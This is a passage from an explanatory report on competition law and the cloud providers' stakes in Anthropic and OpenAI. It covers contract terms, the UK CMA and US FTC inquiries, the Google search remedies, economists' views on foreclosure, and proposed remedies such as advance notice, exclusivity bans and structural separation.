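| What does the contract reserve to the investor? | At least $110 billion of spending, a fee on Claude sales through AWS, and a right to recover old loans out of money it owes Anthropic. | At least $121.3 billion of spending, a fee on Claude sales through Google Cloud, and a right to defer some financing. |
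| What would leaving cost? | The unspent part of the minimum through April 2036, and new homes for work that runs on Trainium. | The unspent part of the minimum through July 2033, and new homes for work that runs on TPUs. |

On these answers, neither company controls Anthropic. The usual objection to the institute's argument is the stronger claim that rival investors keep one another in check. If Amazon raised its prices or held back capacity, Anthropic could give its next contract to Google or Microsoft, either of which would gladly take it. Anthropic has made such choices, committing at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI. Either side can cancel the SpaceXAI agreements with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027.

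The counterargument is that Anthropic still depends on a few firms. It can end its agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. A threat to leave is also weak when no supplier has spare capacity, and Jassy said customers were taking AWS's new AI chips almost as fast as it installed them. Anthropic could hardly replace Amazon in a month, though it could shift its growth to other suppliers within a year or two.

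Anthropic also depends on the cloud providers for sales. Many businesses buy Claude through their existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the cloud provider keeps a fee. Such sales rose from 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to about 44 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Using several clouds reduces this dependence less than it does for compute, because a business that keeps its data and budget at AWS will not readily move to Google for one product. Anthropic warned investors that the arrangements give the cloud providers "visibility into our pricing", and that the providers might put their own computing needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's.

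Lichtenberg also quotes Anthropic's statement that the three "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". These warnings confirm that the conflict of interest von Thun and Hanley described exists in the contracts and that Anthropic's lawyers take it seriously. They are not evidence that any provider has mistreated Anthropic, because companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

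An investor without voting rights can also act outside the contract. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, traced a Trump administration crackdown on Anthropic in June 2026 to a phone call from Jassy. The episode shows that owning shares in a company doesn't guarantee loyalty to it. It is weaker evidence of the stake's power, because the head of a company as large as Amazon can get officials' attention without a stake.

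The objection refutes the claim that Amazon or Google controls Anthropic, but not the claim that Anthropic depends on them. Most of that dependence exists because few companies can supply compute and reach business customers. An AI developer with no cloud investors would have to deal with the same few firms. Forcing Amazon and Google to sell their shares would remove one conflict of interest but leave the $231 billion of contracts in place.

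### Why the CMA dropped its inquiries

The CMA examined both partnerships in 2024 and closed both cases at the first stage, for different reasons. On September 27 it decided that Amazon's deal was too small to review. Under British law at the time, the CMA could review a deal only if the target had UK turnover above £70 million or the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of some product or service in the UK. The deal met neither test, so the CMA did not have to decide whether Amazon had gained material influence over Anthropic.

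Anthropic's turnover was unlikely to meet the test. Its worldwide revenue was only $41 million in 2023, according to Rijo, and had reached $16.3 billion by the first half of 2026. Similarly, Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI escaped review in 2019 because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in Britain.

On November 19 the CMA closed the Google case because it did not believe that Google had gained material influence over Anthropic. Because this finding concerned the relationship itself, it is stronger evidence against the institute's position than the Amazon decision. Google had no votes and no board seat, and Anthropic was free to buy compute elsewhere. The CMA made its finding before Google invested most of its money and before the $121.3 billion contract, but neither the investment nor the contract gave Google a vote.

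Parliament has closed part of the gap. Since January 2025, the CMA has also been able to review a deal when one company has at least a third of a UK market and UK turnover above £350 million, even if the other is small, as long as the smaller one has some link to the UK. Amazon might well meet that test in cloud computing. The CMA would still have to show that a new deal gave Amazon material influence over the other company, which is difficult when the shares are non-voting.

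### The Google search case

The most serious attempt to undo one of these investments came from a lawsuit over Google's dominance of internet search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. That November the US Justice Department proposed remedies that included the sale of Google's Chrome browser and a ban on owning stakes in companies whose AI products might compete with search. The ban would have required Google to sell its shares in Anthropic.

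The department did not need to prove that Google controlled Anthropic, because a court that has found an illegal monopoly can restrict conduct that might help preserve it. People were beginning to ask chatbots the questions they once typed into Google. A minority stake in a possible replacement for search could matter even without voting rights, because it gave Google a share of the profits if the replacement succeeded.

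Anthropic opposed the ban, telling the court in February 2025 that losing Google's investment would give an advantage to OpenAI and Microsoft. Anthropic had an obvious interest in keeping a rich shareholder and avoiding the forced sale of a large block of its stock, but its argument has some merit, since a startup with fewer sources of money may end up more dependent on those that remain. In March 2025 the department dropped the request, citing the risk of unintended consequences for AI. It instead asked that Google notify the authorities before making future AI investments, which would have let them examine each deal before it closed.

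Mehta ruled on remedies on September 2, 2025. He refused to order the sale of Chrome, barred Google from making exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine and its Gemini AI app, and required it to share some search data with competitors. He thought AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been for decades. Google still owned part of Anthropic, one of those AI companies, and invested more than $20 billion in it over the next 15 months.

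Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department filed its own appeal in February. Neither appeal is likely to revive the forced sale of the Anthropic shares, because the department dropped that request before the judge ruled.

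## The FTC inquiry and the dispute over what to do

On January 25, 2024, the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. At the time, the CMA was still deciding whether it could review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The three FTC commissioners voted unanimously for the inquiry and gave the companies 45 days to respond. The inquiry covered all three deals that worried the Open Markets Institute, and the FTC could demand confidential contracts.

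Each company had to provide its agreements, including any side letters, and explain its reasons for the deal. It also had to provide:

- records of its influence over its partner, such as board seats, regular meetings, and discussions of prices, product launches and hiring
- senior managers' analyses of how the deal might affect competition
- documents since January 2022 on exclusivity, privileged access and the supply of compute
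- anything it had given to other governments' inquiries into the same matters

A 6(b) inquiry ends in a report and cannot undo a deal. To undo one, the FTC would have to bring a separate case and prove, for example, that the investment may substantially lessen competition. It could use the inquiry's findings to decide whether to bring such a case.

On July 23, 2024, while the companies were still sending documents, the FTC, the US Justice Department, the European Commission and the CMA issued a joint statement on competition in AI. They saw three main risks: a few companies might control scarce inputs such as chips and compute, large technology companies might extend their existing power into AI, and partnerships might let those companies steer startups away from competing with them. The authorities favored fair dealing, products that work together and a choice of suppliers. They accepted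 that some partnerships may be harmless.

The statement had no legal force, and each authority remained bound by its own law.

### What FTC staff found in the contracts

The inquiry led to a staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which the FTC released on January 17, 2025. To protect trade secrets, staff removed names and combined answers, so readers often learn only that "at least one" partnership contains a particular term.

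At least one partnership let the cloud provider's executives advise the startup, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. The investors used these rights to varying degrees. Staff also pointed out that one person had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. This was Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023. He was an early OpenAI donor, and Microsoft had not appointed him to OpenAI's board, so a list of Microsoft's contractual rights would not have revealed the connection.

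Some contracts gave the investor exclusive or preferential treatment. In at least one partnership, the startup could not release a new model directly to customers before putting it on its investor's cloud, and it could not keep a substantially better model for its own service. Such a startup may still be free to sell through other clouds, but it has lost one way to compete with its investor for customers.

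All three partnerships required the startup to buy cloud services. According to public reports, Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than the $2.55 billion Google had invested in it at the time. FTC staff found documents suggesting that more than one company saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked, although one of the companies had said publicly that they were separate decisions. One document listed reasons for a partnership, starting with the large cloud commitment. One provider noted that it could resell the capacity or use it internally if its partner could not pay.

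Outsiders had known least about the exchange of confidential information. At least one provider saw its partner's weekly revenue trends and customer numbers. One described its partnership as a "crystal ball" that showed what AI infrastructure would be needed over several years. Staff of one partner could work inside the other, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one provider planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models.

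The documents also contain evidence about the institute's claim that an investor competes less with a startup it has funded. Executives of one provider agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI after investing in a partner. This supports the claim much better than Microsoft's retirement of Cortana does. But at least one provider saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, and all three continued to develop models.

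### What staff thought might follow

Staff put their concerns about competition in a separate section on "areas to watch". Cloud providers might reserve scarce compute for their partners, startups might find it too costly to switch providers, and providers might use confidential information to build competing products. Staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law. They wrote that judging the effect on competition would require evidence from other companies in the market, which they had not collected.

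Some of their evidence for these concerns is thin. To show how long a move between clouds can take, they cited a December 2020 change to OpenAI's public code labeled "move to azure", made 17 months after OpenAI agreed to use Azure. But one label on an old model's code does not show when OpenAI moved its main work.

The two Republican commissioners voted to publish the report but dissented from this section. Ferguson argued in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions, and he advised readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". Holyoak shared his concerns in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), but she thought the report left no doubt that the cloud providers play a significant part in shaping AI.

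Their objection is fair, since staff had said that analyzing the effects was beyond the report's scope, but it does not undermine the findings about the contracts. Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman days later, also wrote that the FTC must ensure that large technology companies "do not control AI innovators in order to blunt any potential competitive threats", which is close to the institute's position.

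### US enforcement since the report

The FTC had already opened an antitrust investigation of Microsoft after more than a year of informal interviews with competitors and business partners, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024). Unlike a 6(b) study, such an investigation can lead directly to a lawsuit.

The FTC demanded records going back to 2016, and about a third of its questions concerned AI. Nylen, Sisco and Bass (2025), in *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe*, reported that the agency was examining Microsoft's decision to cut its own AI projects after the OpenAI deal, and whether the company had structured its investment as a partnership to avoid merger review. Those projects were scattered across several divisions and had disappointed Nadella. If he would have cut them anyway, the investment did not cause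 the loss of competition.

Ferguson kept the investigation going. In early 2026 the FTC sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). The agency sought evidence that Microsoft makes Windows and Office harder to use on rival clouds, and information about how Microsoft bundles AI with those products. In *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target* (Feiner, 2026), Microsoft says its practices promote competition, and William Kovacic, a former FTC chairman, says requests like these usually come early in an investigation. The FTC could win a case about licensing and bundling without affecting Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

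The FTC has since begun investigating the startups too, though this inquiry does not concern their investors. In September 2026 the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). In October, Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026) reported that the FTC had demanded records from both companies.

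As of December 2026, neither the FTC nor the Justice Department has publicly challenged any of the three partnerships. The Justice Department came closest with the request it dropped in the Google search case.

Cloud providers have also acquired startups' people and technology without buying the companies or stakes in them. In 2024 Microsoft did this with Inflection, Amazon with Adept and Google with Character.AI. Each hired the startup's chief executive and other staff and licensed its technology. This can weaken a startup more than a minority investment does, because the startup loses the people who built its models.

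In February 2026 several US senators wrote to the antitrust agencies about deals of this kind, but their letter could not compel the agencies to act. Existing law can apply to at least some of these deals. In 2024 the UK's CMA treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, and then cleared it.

### The economic dispute

In *How Big Tech's AI Startup Alliances Could Harm Competition* (2024), the law professor John Kirkwood gave six ways in which these deals might do damage:

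1. The investor could have the startup drop a product that competes with its own.
2. Either company could slow or redirect its research to avoid competing with the other.
3. The two could raise prices, by agreement or by exchanging information about them.
4. The investor could have the startup refuse to supply one of the investor's rivals, or make supply more expensive.
5. The investor could extend its power into another market by withholding the startup's technology from competitors there.
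6. The two companies could hold down the pay of specialists who have few other employers.

Kirkwood knew of no example of the first or third, and he accepted that material harm was "not yet demonstrable". He also thought the deals could increase competition by giving startups money, computing power and customers.

The FTC's document about double spending now makes the second harm the best supported. Microsoft's former exclusive rights resemble the fourth. Until April 2026, rival clouds could not offer OpenAI's API, although their customers could still buy from OpenAI directly or use another developer's models. The sixth looks doubtful for the best-known researchers, because employers who could hold down pay would probably not need to spend what Google reportedly did to bring Noam Shazeer back from Character.AI. FTC staff cited a Wall Street Journal report that Google paid $2.7 billion in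 that deal.

The economist Vivek Ghosal, by contrast, found the market dynamic and relatively competitive and saw no reason for the government to investigate at the time, according to ProMarket's *Big Tech-AI Investment Symposium*, the series that also included Kirkwood's essay. He may be right about AI models but wrong about the cloud, since many developers can compete fiercely while depending on the same three cloud suppliers. Stacey Dogan, another contributor, argued that the investigations are justified even if the market is competitive today, because they deter misconduct and help the authorities learn what to look for.

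Jonathan Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, sees the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers as an efficient division of labor. Cloud companies supply capital and computing infrastructure, developers supply expertise in building models, and the partnership saves a startup the cost of building its own data centers. He adds that developers typically work with several platforms, which makes it harder for any one platform to shut out rivals.

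Anthropic fits this description well. OpenAI is a large exception, because it used Azure exclusively for years. Barnett's article describes the market as of December 31, 2025, when OpenAI still could not offer its API through any cloud but Azure.

Barnett also argues that technology companies often lose their lead, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone appeared. But Nokia did not own part of Apple, and Mark Lemley and Matt Wansley, two law professors whom Kirkwood quotes, think today's leaders have kept their lead partly by investing in the startups that might displace them.

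Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024), who also opposed intervention, argued in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* that restricting large technology companies' deals with startups could remove an important source of competition. They pointed out that Google, Meta and Amazon had far more data than OpenAI but had still failed to match ChatGPT. This is good evidence that data alone does not decide which company succeeds, but much weaker evidence about compute, because OpenAI was using Microsoft's.

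### Telling foreclosure from efficient financing

Most of the contract terms fit both accounts. A cloud provider will offer cash and compute for shares whether it simply wants to fund a promising startup or wants to keep the startup from becoming a rival. How the provider treats companies it has not invested in would be better evidence.

Suppose a provider loses $1 of profit by refusing to rent chips to its partner's competitor. If it owns 14.6 percent of its partner, as Amazon does of Anthropic, the partner's profit must rise by about $6.85 (1 ÷ 0.146) for the provider's share of the gain to cover the loss. For Microsoft, which owns 27 percent of OpenAI, the figure is about $3.70. On these numbers, a minority stake gives a provider a fairly weak reason to turn away its partner's competitors.

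The incentive to refuse is stronger during a shortage, because the provider can rent the same chips to someone else and may lose almost nothing. Refusing might also help its own AI products, even if the provider had no stake in a startup.

One document the FTC obtained shows how hard it is to establish a motive. A cloud provider wrote that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of its scarce AI chips at steep discounts. If those customers were its partners, and others were willing to pay more, this could be a sign of foreclosure. But the provider described this as a problem, which does not sound like a plan to keep chips from rivals, and large customers get discounts in most industries. An authority could learn more by comparing partners' prices and waiting times with those of similar customers, before and after the investment.

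Exclusivity is easier to defend if it lasts only as long as the investor needs to recover the cost of building special capacity. Budgets from before a deal would show whether the investor was already planning to cut its own research, and internal messages would show whether its product teams used the startup's confidential information. Other investors' offers would also be useful evidence. If a startup turned down similar amounts from funds with no cloud business, it probably saw some advantage in the partnership. FTC staff could not tell whether startups could have obtained the capital and compute without accepting the other terms.

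### What the proposed remedies would do

Advance notice would help authorities review deals before it is too late. Nylen and colleagues reported that Microsoft did not tell competition authorities about its OpenAI investment beforehand. The gap in notification predates the AI deals. A 2021 FTC study found 616 acquisitions by five large technology companies that had not required notice, 94 of them above the usual size threshold. Undoing a deal years later is difficult. The FTC tried to reverse Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and lost, although it has appealed.

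Notice would cost startups some legal fees and delay their funding. This would matter little in a multibillion-dollar investment but could hurt a small company that was running out of cash, so a rule should exempt small deals. Barnett objects that the notice the Justice Department wanted from Google went well beyond ordinary merger law. Notice is still the least burdensome of the remedies, and it can be justified without proving that the deals are harmful. It would achieve less in Britain and the European Union, where an authority would still have to show influence or control.

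Bans on exclusivity would help startups that want to use several clouds, as well as cloud providers that want to sell those startups' models. How much a ban would hurt a startup's fundraising depends on when it needs the money. Anthropic has raised tens of billions of dollars without giving any cloud provider exclusive supply rights. OpenAI was in a weaker position in 2019, when it had little to sell and its co-founder Elon Musk had withdrawn his support. Without exclusivity, Microsoft might have invested less or asked for a larger share of the profits.

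A limit of a few years would keep some of that incentive. The rule would also have to cover clauses that require a startup to release its models first on its investor's cloud, or investors could use those instead. Very large spending commitments could also get around the rule, because a startup that has promised most of its budget to one provider has little left for others.

Authorities could reduce lock-in by making it easier to switch cloud providers. They could limit the fees for moving data and require providers to make their services work with those of competitors. Startups would probably save money, but providers might offer fewer free credits if they expected startups to leave sooner. Startups would still be bound by any minimum spending commitments, and those that relied on one provider's specialized chips would still have to adapt their software.

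The Open Markets Institute, whose 2024 roadmap with Mozilla proposed using competition policy to keep AI open, would go further and stop cloud platforms from owning AI developers. A cloud provider with no stake in a startup would have less reason to favor it over other customers, and the startup would no longer have to worry about offending a shareholder that also competes with it.

The effect of separating cloud providers from AI developers would depend on whether the rule covered in-house developers. If it applied only to outside investments, Google would still own both its cloud business and Google DeepMind, which makes its Gemini models, and could still favor Gemini. Extending the rule to in-house work would force Google to split up, and the government would need far stronger evidence of harm than the FTC has published.

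Separation could also reduce startups' funding more than any other remedy would. By January 2025, the three companies' publicly reported investments in OpenAI and Anthropic totaled about $24.3 billion. Both startups can now raise money from many other sources, and Anthropic can sell shares to the public. A new developer without revenue has fewer choices, so a ban might protect today's leaders from future competitors. Cloud providers could respond by hiring staff and licensing technology from more startups, unless the rule also covered those deals.
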